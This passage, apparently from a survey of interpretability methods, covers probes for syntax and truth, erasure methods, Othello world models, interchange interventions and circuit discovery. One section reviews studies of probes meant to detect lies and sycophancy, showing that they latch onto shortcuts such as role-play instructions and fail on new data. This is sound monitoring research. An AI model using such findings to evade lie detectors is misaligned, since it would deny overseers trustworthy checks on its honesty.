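| Structural | All | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Orthogonal structural | All | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head word | All | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |
| Structural | Anaphor agreement | 0.165 | 0.019 | 0.268 |
| Orthogonal structural | Anaphor agreement | 0.173 | 0.002 | 0.364 |
| Control | Anaphor agreement | 0.025 | 1.0 | 0.005 |
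| Control | Irregular forms | 0.287 | 0.009 | 0.299 |

None of the syntax probes predicted overall accuracy. Adding the control probe to the structural probe raised adjusted R² only from 0.049 to 0.051. Among the 13 phenomena, the structural and orthogonal probes each had a significant result only for anaphor agreement (whether words like "himself" match the noun they refer to), and the head word probe had no significant results. The control probe predicted performance on a grammar test of irregular forms, such as unusual past tenses.

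Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the anaphor result is probably spurious, since a probe with no grammar in it can also predict accuracy on a grammatical test. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because the control probe did not predict anaphor agreement, and including it in the regression left the structural probe's slope almost unchanged, at 0.168. They also mention a better reason for caution, which is that the models scored close to the maximum on anaphor agreement. Accuracies ranged only from about 93% to 100%, so a few weaker models could produce the whole trend.

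### What the null result shows

A narrow range of scores can also hide a real relationship. The study covered only 32 models, whose overall accuracy on BLiMP ranged from about 78% to 86%. For the structural probe, the reported figures imply a 95% confidence interval of about −0.04 to 0.30 for the slope of accuracy against probe score. At a slope of 0.30, the gap of roughly 15 points between the lowest and highest probe scores would correspond to 4.5 points of accuracy, over half the observed range. The study found no clear relationship, but its results don't rule out one of that size.

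To see how much a narrow range matters, suppose that probe scores and accuracy had a correlation of 0.6 across a very wide range of models, and that probe scores in this sample varied only 40% as much. The expected correlation in the sample would be:

0.6 × 0.4 / √(1 − 0.6² + 0.6² × 0.4²) ≈ 0.29

The correlation in the study was about 0.28. With 32 models, a true correlation of 0.29 would fail to reach significance more often than not. The result is therefore compatible with a wider relationship, but doesn't show that one exists.

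The regressions are also weak evidence about any single model. All 32 models could rely on parse trees equally and still score differently on BLiMP for other reasons, such as rare words. The null result is evidence against using probe scores to rank models by their grammar, but it doesn't show that the grammatical information in their activations goes unused.

Agarwal and colleagues therefore also compared results within each model. They chose four difficult sets of pairs, where accuracies varied far more, and checked whether the structural probe recovered the link that mattered, such as the one between "guests" and "donate". If a model relied on that link, the probe and the model should tend to succeed on the same sentences. In three of the four sets, the probe and the model succeeded or failed together only 40–60% of the time for most models, roughly what would happen if their results were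 unrelated and each were right about half the time. They also compared probe scores on sentences from pairs a model got right with those from pairs it got wrong. At least five models had significantly higher probe scores on the pairs they got right in only 8 of the 67 sets.

These results are stronger evidence against the probes because a narrow range of scores across models can't explain them. But they may partly reflect the labels. In "The plays about art have alarmed Mitchell", "plays" agrees with "have", yet the grammatical scheme behind the labels links "plays" to "alarmed". The researchers had to drop such sentences from this check, which left 236 and 345 pairs in the two subject–verb agreement sets. A model might track agreement correctly through some other analysis of the sentence, which a probe trained on this scheme could miss.

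### When the data change

Testing a probe on new sentences guards against memorised examples, but those sentences usually come from the same source as the training data, so any shortcut that works on the training data will also work on them. This matters most for probes meant to detect whether a statement is true or a model is lying, because people want to use them in situations nobody has labelled.

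*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes separated simple true and false statements almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. On negated versions of the same statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, so they consistently called true statements false and false ones true. They may have detected whether the things in a sentence belong together, as Paris and France do in both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France". Probes from the middle layers did work on negated statements. Both groups of probes were equally accurate on the simple statements, so a researcher couldn't have used that accuracy to decide which layer to trust.

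In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025), Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model's own answers were correct on seven datasets, including general knowledge, biology and mathematics. Probes transferred between similar general-knowledge datasets but mostly failed elsewhere, and training on all the datasets except the target did not fix this. The activations they plotted clustered by task, and differed much less between right and wrong answers. A probe that scores well on one dataset may therefore have learned what mistakes look like on that task.

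Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. Their probes reached an AUROC above 0.95 within each kind of data and transferred well among five kinds of truth, from definitions to ethics. They scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which a model abandons its original answer to agree with a user who claims to be an expert. But a probe trained on all these kinds of data did well on each, so Ying and colleagues argue that a general direction for truth exists and that probes trained on narrower data fail to find it.

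These results conflict less than they seem to, because Azizian and colleagues left the target task out of the training mixture, while Ying and colleagues' joint probe was trained on examples of every kind of lie in its test. The joint probe's success shows that one direction can fit all of those kinds, but not that it would detect a new one. Probes do sometimes transfer, though. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that, in Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on simple facts generally classified answers to MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, better than probes trained on MMLU itself.

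More varied training data can repair some failures. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) studied deception probes that had AUROCs above 0.96 on clean benchmarks but failed when the data changed. After training on text in more styles, the same kind of probe averaged 0.979–0.983 on styles it had not encountered. Kumar therefore blames the failures on narrow training data.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for the shortcuts directly. They asked three open models factual questions, once as a helpful assistant and once in a role such as a flat-earther, and evaluated eight probes from earlier work. Most of these separated the true answers from the false ones well. But every false answer followed an instruction to play a role and no true answer did, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. The researchers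 then placed both answers after the same role-play instruction.

They also built a test in which truth and obedience conflict. A model has to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The probe then scores the reply "(13)", which is correct but breaks the formatting rule, and the reply "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. The table gives AUROCs for some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

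| How the probe was trained | Different instructions | Same instruction | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| New probe from von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

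The probes' training data explain some of this pattern. The probe trained on different replies to the same prompt could not have learned to rely on the prompt, and its score barely changed when both answers followed the same instruction. But the lies in its training data contradicted information in the prompt, which may be why it scored disobedient answers as dishonest and ranked the wrong sum above the right one 97% of the time.

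For their own probe, von Klinski and colleagues added training questions with instructions to answer falsely, so that the true answer was not always the obedient one. That training makes the probe's perfect score on the last test unsurprising, so its 0.976 on the role-play answers is better evidence. Even so, a probe can pass tests for known shortcuts and still fail elsewhere. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the obedience test and two others like it, but scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the same role-play instruction. It was probably relying on something that none of the tests covered.

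## Does the model use the information a probe finds?

Ravichander and colleagues found that probes could detect tense in their networks even when tense didn't help with the task. To test whether a model uses a piece of information, a researcher can remove it, or replace it with the corresponding information from another input, and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

### Removing a value or replacing it

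Suppose a layer has only two activations, and a linear probe that tells nouns from verbs has the weights u = (0.6, 0.8), which form a direction of length 1. The probe's reading of a word is the weighted sum h·u. A noun with the activations h = (5, 0) has a reading of 3, and a verb with the activations g = (1, −2) has a reading of −1. To remove the direction, the researcher subtracts however much of it each word contains:

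h′ = h − (h·u)u

This turns the noun into (3.2, −2.4) and the verb into (1.6, −1.2). Both now have a reading of 0, so the probe can't tell them apart. To give the noun the verb's value instead, she adds the difference between the two readings:

h′ = h + (g·u − h·u)u = (5, 0) − 4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, −3.2)

The noun now has the verb's reading of −1, and nothing at right angles to u has changed.

Replacing the information is usually a more demanding test than removing it. If removal makes the model worse, the researcher may just have damaged it. After a replacement, a model that uses the information should treat the noun as a verb, and damage alone is unlikely to produce that particular mistake.

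Removing one direction may also not remove all the information. After the removal above, the noun is still twice as far from zero as the verb. If nouns and verbs generally differ in this way, a new probe could separate them again. She could remove the new probe's direction too, but with only two activations nothing would be left.

### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used repeated removal on Google's BERT model. They trained a linear classifier to predict a property such as part of speech, removed the directions it relied on, and trained another classifier on what remained, repeating this until a new classifier did at most one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label. Then they passed the altered activations to BERT's final step, which predicts words, and measured how often it still predicted the right word.

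Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of randomly chosen directions to measure how much damage came from deletion alone. BERT started at about 94% accuracy because the input in this version of the test included the word it had to predict.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy (%) | Word accuracy after erasure (%) | Word accuracy after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
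| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probe accuracy was a poor guide to the effect of erasure. Probes detected the starts of phrases far more accurately than guessing would (59%), yet erasing this information slightly improved BERT's predictions. Grammatical relations had the lowest probe accuracy, but erasing them harmed predictions the most. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of erasure was about 0.09 (p = 0.871). But with six data points a correlation has to reach nearly 0.9 to be significant, so this result can't rule out a fairly strong relationship. The phrase boundary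 result is better evidence, though it shows only that BERT's last step doesn't need the boundaries. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words and erased the boundaries from middle layers, predictions got somewhat worse.

With the words hidden and the 12 part-of-speech tags erased, BERT's accuracy fell from 82% to 17% on determiners such as "the", but only from 47% to 35% on verbs. BERT also began to put nouns and verbs where small grammatical words belonged, in one case "rotate" instead of "and". We would expect this kind of error from a model that has lost information about parts of speech.

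The result for grammatical relations is much weaker. Random removal alone accounted for 82 of the 87 points lost, which is unsurprising because BERT represents each word with only 768 numbers. With the words hidden, accuracy was 4.67% after either erasure or random removal.

### Gentler erasers

*LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average activations. Removing the directions along which the averages differ is therefore enough, and the paper derives the smallest edit that does so. To erase 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT, this method removed 17 dimensions, while the older method removed 360. The two methods also give different answers about where BERT uses the tags, because the older one had its largest effect at layer 6 and the new one at layer 11.

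*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated part of the original study with three erasers. BERT predicted words with 94.1% accuracy before any removal. The table shows its accuracy after each eraser was applied, with the random control for that eraser in brackets.

| Eraser | Grammatical relation (%) | Part of speech, 45 tags (%) |
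|---|---|---|
| Repeated removal | 8.7 (4.7) | 14.6 (4.9) |
| Mean projection | 79.5 (94.0) | 65.4 (93.9) |
| LEACE | 86.8 (93.7) | 71.0 (94.0) |

With repeated removal, erasing random directions did more damage than erasing the directions that carried the property, so the method gave no evidence that BERT used the property. With the gentler erasers, the random control did almost no damage, but erasing the property still did harm. BERT's last step does seem to use grammatical relations, but losing them lowers performance by 7 to 15 points instead of 87.

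Larger models also depend on part-of-speech information. When *LEACE* erased it from every layer of Meta's LLaMA 7B, the model needed 1.73 bits to encode each byte of text, up from 0.69. Random removal left the figure at 0.69. A cruder erasure method raised it to 3.24, so the estimated reliance still depends heavily on the method.

Erasure can also understate what a model uses. These methods block only linear classifiers, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that nonlinear ones may still recover the property. The later layers of a network are also nonlinear, so they may recover it too. When Elazar and colleagues erased the 12 tags from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on the following layers recovered most of the information, losing only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. A model that performs just as well after an erasure may therefore have recovered the information the researcher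 removed.

### A model that tracks a board it never saw

The strongest evidence that a probe can find information a model uses comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the colours of discs across the board, which can change many times during a game.

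*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes a small language model trained on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as "C4", and the model never received the rules or a picture of the board. On new games, its top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, against 93% for an untrained copy. To check whether the model had memorised its training games, the researchers trained another copy only on games that began with three of the four possible opening moves. That copy's top choice was illegal 0.02% of the time.

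They then trained probes to say whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes did badly, but small neural networks got only 1.7% of squares wrong at the best layer. The same kind of probe got at least 25% wrong on the untrained copy.

To test whether the model used this board, they chose a square and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output showed a different disc there. If the edited board had N legal moves, they took the model's N highest-ranked moves and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves missed. Measured against the edited board, the model made an average of 2.68 errors when its activations were left unchanged and 0.12 when they were adjusted.

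They also edited the activations to represent boards that no legal game could produce, and the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The model can't have memorised which moves follow from a position that never occurs. Each edited board determines the exact set of moves the model should predict, which makes this much stronger evidence than a drop in accuracy.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that the nonlinear probe, rather than the model, computed the board. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely removed this worry by replacing the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move. A linear probe's accuracy at the best layer rose from 75.0% to 99.6%. The original labels had hidden the pattern because "mine" means black on one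 turn and white on the next, and a weighted sum can't make that switch.

Editing the board became simpler too. To turn one of the opponent's discs into the current player's, Nanda and colleagues added the probe's "mine" direction p to the activations x at each layer, multiplied by a constant α:

x′ = x + αp

This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc and reduced errors from 2.73 to 0.02.

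### What the board edits leave open

Both groups had to edit several layers. In an example from Li and colleagues, the model restored the original disc in the layer right after the first edit, and stopped doing so only after they repeated the edit in later layers. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) describes the activations as scratch paper, on which several layers build the board while others already use it. Changing the board may therefore require edits at many layers, even though a probe can read it from one.

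The model also does not always need the whole board. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the correct moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the correct board, and that this became more common towards the end. The usual account, given in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), is therefore incomplete, because it has the model update its representation of the board first and then use it to find legal moves. Late in a game there are few empty squares and more of them are legal, so a simpler rule might be enough. Edits to the representation still worked in these positions, with an average of 0.112 errors, so the model can evidently respond to it even when it may have found the moves another way.

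The edits also don't reveal how the model works out the board. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, found signs of many local rules that are usually right. For example, when a player moves to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, one rule pushes the model towards treating B4, C4 and D4 as that player's. This is a mistake if B4 or C4 still belongs to the opponent after the move, but later layers correct it. A reader of the report replied that an ordinary program for checking moves would look much the same if all its checks ran in parallel, so a collection of local rules could still amount to an algorithm.

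The training games also matter. Li and colleagues trained another copy on about 110,000 games between expert players, and it chose illegal moves 5.17% of the time. The best nonlinear probe of this copy still labelled over 90% of squares correctly. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) report in *From States to Dynamics* that Vafa and colleagues found that a model trained on championship games would accept a move after one opening and reject it after another that led to the same board. When they replaced a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, it also produced mostly invalid games. A model that relied only on the board would do neither, and the copy trained on random games did treat identical boards alike.

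*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports that seven other language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, also learned the layout of the board. Edits to a model's internal representation seem to be less reliable in chess. *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar) reports a success rate of 88% with linear probes, judged by the probability the model gave to legal moves, and 41% with sparse autoencoders.

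### Testing a whole algorithm

Othello researchers know exactly what the board should look like after each move, but for most tasks a researcher has only a guess about the steps a model takes. Geiger and colleagues developed interchange interventions to test such guesses. The researcher writes down an algorithm, picks one of its intermediate values, and proposes a place in the network that holds it. She then runs the model on two inputs, copies the activations at that place from one run into the other, and checks whether the answer changes as the algorithm predicts. Cheng and colleagues similarly moved activations from one arithmetic problem into another.

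Suppose a model has to say "yes" if a price lies between two limits. One possible algorithm checks whether the price is at least the lower limit (A) and at most the upper limit (B), and answers "yes" if both are true. With limits of $3 and $5, a price of $2 makes A false and B true, and a price of $8 makes A true and B false, so the answer is "no" in both cases. But if a researcher copies A from the $8 run into the $2 run, both values are true, and the model should say "yes" if it uses this algorithm. Copying the output of the $8 run would still give "no". Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the model's answer matches the algorithm's.

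Networks often spread a value over many activations, so there may be no obvious place to copy. Distributed alignment search, also from Geiger and colleagues, looks for one. It uses a rotation R, which describes the same activations with a new set of axes, and assigns the first few axes to the value. If h comes from the run the researcher is changing, g comes from the other run, and S keeps only the chosen axes, the swap is:

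h′ = Rᵀ[S R g + (I − S) R h]

With a single axis, this is the replacement formula from the noun and verb example. Training adjusts R so that the model's answers after a swap match the algorithm's as often as possible, while the model's weights stay fixed.

In 2023, Wu, Geiger and colleagues used this method on Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters, as it did a price task like the one above. They found a close match between the model and an algorithm with two true-or-false values. The match held when they changed the inputs and the wording of the instructions.

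### When a swap works through an unused pathway

Because the search selects for any rotation that produces the right answers, it may find one that works for the wrong reason. Makelov and colleagues, whose experiment with two directions appeared earlier, explained how. A network that should output its input x could have three activations, h = (x, 0, x), and output 2h₂ + h₃. Its output then comes entirely from the third activation. The first also tracks x but has no effect on the output, and the second would affect the output if it changed, but it is always 0.

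Suppose we replace the x = 2 run's value along the direction halfway between the first two activations with the value from the x = 6 run. This changes the activations from (2, 0, 2) to (4, 2, 2), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 2 = 6. That is the right answer for x = 6, but the swap didn't change the third activation, which is the only one the network normally uses. Instead, it sent information from the first activation through the second, a pathway that is otherwise dormant. Lin and Liu use the term "pathway exclusivity" for the assumption that this doesn't happen.

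A researcher can look for this problem by swapping each part separately. Copying only the first or only the second activation leaves the output at 2, but copying the third changes it to 6. She can also check whether the edited activations ever occur in normal use. In this network they don't, because the second activation is never 2.

In a 2024 reply to Makelov and colleagues, Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They also argued that the illusions found in real models came from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated the swaps. The three-activation network shows that perfect results on swaps don't guarantee the right pathway, but it doesn't show how often the search goes wrong in practice.

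### When the mapping does the work

A rotation is a fairly restrictive way of matching a network to an algorithm. Interchange interventions don't require one in general, and a model might store some values in a more complicated form. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues (2025) removed this restriction and proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, a sufficiently flexible mapping can match any network to any algorithm.

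The main reason is that a network's activations usually differ for every input, so they are enough to identify it. A flexible mapping can work out the input from the activations, compute the values the algorithm calls for, and turn the swapped values back into activations that lead to the required answer. The mapping can then perform every step of the algorithm itself.

Sutter and colleagues also demonstrated this on language models with random weights. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". The untrained models couldn't do the task, but with flexible mappings they reached an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100%. Large probes have the same problem, but it is more serious here because the researcher's own tool produced even the evidence from interventions.

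The most common reply is to allow only simple mappings, such as rotations. A rotation can't compare a price with a limit, so if the swaps work, the network must have done most of that computation itself. But this reply assumes that models store values in a linear form. A successful search can support that assumption, but a failed one can't refute it. For example, someone who searched the Othello model for black and white discs using only linear tools would have wrongly concluded that it didn't represent the board accurately.

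Researchers can allow more complicated mappings if they test those mappings on untrained networks and on inputs unlike those used for fitting. Geiger, Harding and Icard argued in 2025 that questions about which computation a system carries out are best studied together with generalisation and prediction. In the price task, for example, a researcher could fit the mapping on prices below $10 and test it on prices in the hundreds. If the swaps still gave the predicted answers, the mapping alone would be unlikely to explain them, because it was not fitted to prices in that range.

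## Does a circuit explain more than the prompts used to find it?

In the price task, the researcher wrote down an algorithm first and then looked for it in the network. Many researchers instead start by finding the parts of a network that produce a behaviour, and then try to work out what each part does. Those parts and the connections between them are called a circuit. Since researchers find a circuit using a particular set of prompts, it may describe only how the model handles those prompts.

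### How to find a circuit

*MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) describes the usual procedure for finding a circuit. The researcher first chooses a behaviour, writes prompts that produce it, and picks a measure of how strongly the model shows it. She then decides what counts as a part of the model. GPT-2 small, for example, has 144 attention heads (units that move information between tokens) and 12 feed-forward blocks, with about 32,000 connections between them. Finally, she disables connections, checking the behaviour after each removal, until only the connections the behaviour needs are left.

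A researcher can disable part of a model by setting the part's output to zero, replacing it with an average, or overwriting it with the part's output on a matched prompt. For example, she might match "When John and Mary went to the shop, Mary gave a drink to" with a version that swaps a name, so that the answer is no longer "John". Overwriting a part then removes only what differs between the two prompts. If a part does the same thing on both, overwriting it has no effect, so it won't appear in her circuit.

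### The indirect-object circuit

The best-known circuit comes from *Interpretability in the Wild*, in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The correct answer is "Mary", the indirect object. They wrote 15 templates, each with the names in either order, and filled them with random names, places and objects. The model scored the correct name higher than the other 99.3% of the time. Their main measure was the logit difference, the correct name's score minus the other name's, which averaged 3.56.

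Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. For each head, they replaced its direct contribution to the output with its contribution on a sentence with three unrelated names, and measured how far the logit difference fell. Three late heads, called "name movers", mattered most. They attend mainly to "Mary" and copy it. Wang and colleagues then repeated the procedure to find the heads that influence the name movers, and the heads that influence those. The circuit has 26 heads, which together detect the repeated name, steer attention away from it and copy the remaining one.

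A teacher who had never seen GPT-2 could have suggested those three steps. But the experiments also revealed something the task doesn't determine. Heads could steer attention away from "John" by passing on either the name itself or its position in the sentence. Wang and colleagues altered the two signals separately and found that, approximately:

logit difference = 2.31 × P + 0.99 × T

P is 1 if the position signal is correct and −1 if it points to the other name. T is defined the same way for the name signal, except that it is 0 if the signal carries an unrelated name. The position signal matters more than twice as much as the name signal, although a different system could do the task using names alone.

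### What the prompts leave out

To run the circuit by itself, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every other head with an average, which removes only the information that varies across the averaged sentences. One name is always repeated in the original sentences, and averaging over those would have preserved that fact, so they used sentences with three different names instead. They also averaged each template separately to keep the grammar intact. The circuit therefore shows how GPT-2 chooses between two names, but not how it determines that the next word should be a name. The feed-forward blocks also kept running, and the model couldn't do the task when the researchers disabled every block after the first.

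An imaginary model shows how badly this can go wrong. One part, the pointer, works out whether the answer is the first or the second name, and another part, the copier, copies the name from that position. A researcher uses only prompts in which the answer comes first. The pointer's output is then always the same, so replacing it with its average changes nothing and she leaves it out of her circuit. She then rewords the prompts to put the answer second, and keeps her old averages:

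| Prompts | Logit difference, full model | Logit difference, circuit | Circuit as share of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer first (used to find the circuit) | 4.0 | 3.8 | 95% |
| Answer second (reworded) | 4.0 | −3.8 | −95% |

The frozen pointer still indicates the name that comes first, so the circuit copies the wrong name with high confidence. If she had taken new averages from the reworded prompts, the pointer would have been frozen on "second" and the circuit would have scored 95% again. She might then have concluded that the circuit generalises, even though the answer came from her averages.

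### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for a circuit C found in a model M. F is the average logit difference, and K is any set of heads from C.

- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- Completeness: |F(M without K) − F(C without K)| is small for every K.
- Minimality: for every head v in C, there is some K not containing v for which |F(C without K) − F(C without K and v)| is large.

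Their circuit reached 87% of the model's logit difference. Completeness is a stricter requirement than faithfulness, because a model may have two separate circuits that can each do the task. Either one would be faithful, but neither would be complete, because the model would still work without it. GPT-2 has this kind of redundancy. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit.

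They couldn't test every possible K. Random sets and whole groups of heads gave small gaps, but a search for the worst sets found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the circuit is not complete. Measuring faithfulness alone would not have revealed this. A simpler version of the circuit left out the backup heads and the "negative" heads, which lower the score of the name they look at. It differed from the model by only 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit, but it was much easier to show that it was incomplete.

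A faithfulness score also depends on how the researcher calculates it. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six choices, such as whether to disable heads or connections and what to put in their place. Every study it compares differs from all the others in at least one. Khadka uses another formula:

f = 1 − KL / KL_cut

KL measures how far the circuit's next-token probabilities are from the model's, and KL_cut is the same distance with every connection cut. KL covers the whole vocabulary, while the logit difference compares only two names, so 87% on one measure isn't comparable with 0.87 on the other.

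### New prompts

If GPT-2 finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, repeating both names should make it choose the wrong name more often. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John gives away the milk. The model then preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors. This was a successful new prediction, but it is weak evidence for these 26 heads in particular, because the teacher's rule of choosing the name that isn't repeated predicts the same errors.

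*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tested the circuit on two kinds of prompt that it should be unable to solve if the three-step account is right. The full model did worse on them, but the isolated circuit kept scoring well, and most of its heads behaved almost exactly as they had on the original prompts. The circuit was therefore no longer faithful to the model, and the three-step account did not predict the circuit's behaviour.

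Using one circuit for all the prompts can also hide differences in how a model handles them. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each prompt. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups according to the order of the names. In Pythia-160M, an open model of similar size, they grouped by the wording of the template. Both models received the same kinds of prompt, so no one could have predicted this difference from a description of the task.

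Franco and colleagues also found that one of GPT-2's name movers receives different information in the two orders. When the answer is the second name, earlier heads mark it as the second item in a pair. When the answer is the first name, they give more general cues about parallel structure. A language model wrote these descriptions, and Franco and colleagues consider them suggestive rather than conclusive.

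### How many circuits fit the same behaviour?

Khadka compared circuits for seven behaviours with random sets of connections of the same size, and the random sets scored 0. So not just any few hundred connections will work, but a different few hundred still might.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examined networks small enough to check exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three units and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Like Cummins's multiplying machines, such networks could get the same answers in different ways, for example by computing "A or B, but not both" or "A without B, or B without A".

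Eighty-five circuits did the task perfectly by themselves, and there were on average about 536 consistent ways to interpret each circuit's units as logical steps. The median number of explanations found this way rose from 38 in networks with two units per layer to 910,000 in networks with five. Some circuits may differ only by a unit that does nothing useful, but choosing the sparsest circuits still left more than one explanation. The number of explanations fell when a network had to learn several tasks at once, so the problem may be less severe in language models, which learn many tasks.

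In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a circuit for the indirect-object task in GPT-2, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The first circuit had 1,158 connections and the second 1,289. With everything else set to zero, each produced the right name every time, yet they shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of those in either circuit. Chen and colleagues conclude that each circuit is one valid way to do the task, not the only one.

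The two circuits are less independent than that figure suggests. They share 96 connections, whereas two random sets of these sizes would share about 46, and the search was meant to avoid any overlap. Chen and colleagues nevertheless describe the overlap as close to chance. When they removed the first circuit from the model, accuracy fell to 46%, even though the second circuit lost only those 96 connections. Either the shared connections are important or the remaining connections outside the second circuit interfere with it.

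Further searches also pointed to a common core. Eleven connections shared by 20 circuits were enough to produce the right name over 90% of the time, and three of those were enough to produce it 86.7% of the time. When Chen and colleagues excluded those three, they couldn't find a circuit with more than 80% accuracy on the whole task. They did find good circuits without them when they treated the two name orders as separate tasks, so whether the model has an indispensable core depends on what counts as one behaviour.

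Those three connections run from the input through the first feed-forward block to a late head, and from there to the output. Wang and colleagues had identified this head as a negative one, meaning that it normally works against the correct name. In the tiny circuit, nothing directs the head's attention to particular words. It probably attends to all the words equally and lowers a name's score each time the name appears, so the repeated name loses twice as much. If so, the circuit gets the right answer in a different way from the full model.

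The circuit found also depends on the search method. Chen and colleagues got different circuits with one method when they changed only the names in the prompts, and with another when they changed the order in which they checked the heads within each layer. Circuits from a third method agreed more when they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token rather than just give the right name. The lowest overlap between two runs rose from 6% to 34%.

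### Comparing circuits and their parts

Two researchers may disagree about how similar the same circuits are. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained models to predict the next step of short logical proofs, then compared an ordinary model with one in which 75% of the weights were zero. They listed the ten top-scoring heads in each circuit and divided the number on both lists by the number on either. The apparently strong evidence of a shared mechanism, an overlap of 0.666, depended on how the software broke ties. Many heads had tied scores, and the software ranked those heads in the order it had numbered them. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028. Overlap between groups of connections was 0.163, about the same as the 0.155 they got from random sampling.

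Sheng and Fu also report a result that doesn't rely on comparing two models. Some proofs required the model to combine rules, for example to prove "p and q" as part of proving "(p and q) or r". In the sparse model, they removed the components that were in the circuit for a combined proof but not in the circuits for the separate rules. Accuracy on combined proofs fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task. Accuracy on the separate rules stayed at 99.5% or higher, so the damage was selective, as the intervention test requires.

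Instead of attention heads, some researchers build circuits from sparse features, the dictionary entries that sparse autoencoders produce. These features have stability problems too. Lin and Liu cite an experiment by Leask and colleagues in which about a third of the features in a larger dictionary were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data. The parts available for a circuit therefore depend partly on dictionary size.

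Joshi and colleagues warn that automatic descriptions of features can score highly even on random structure, so an untrained network is an important baseline. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, recommend running a method on random models and confirming that it does worse. Franco and colleagues used a different check for the signals between heads. A signal passed if a language model accepted its description more often for text that strongly activates the signal than for random text. In GPT-2 small, 63% of signals passed, compared with 31% in Google's Gemma-2 2B. The check rules out descriptions vague enough to fit anything, but signals in an untrained network might also pass, because even random weights will produce directions that respond to particular words.

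### What a limited number of experiments can establish

Researchers can test a circuit on only some of the prompts a model might receive. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) works out which claims about circuits such tests can establish and how many experiments that takes.

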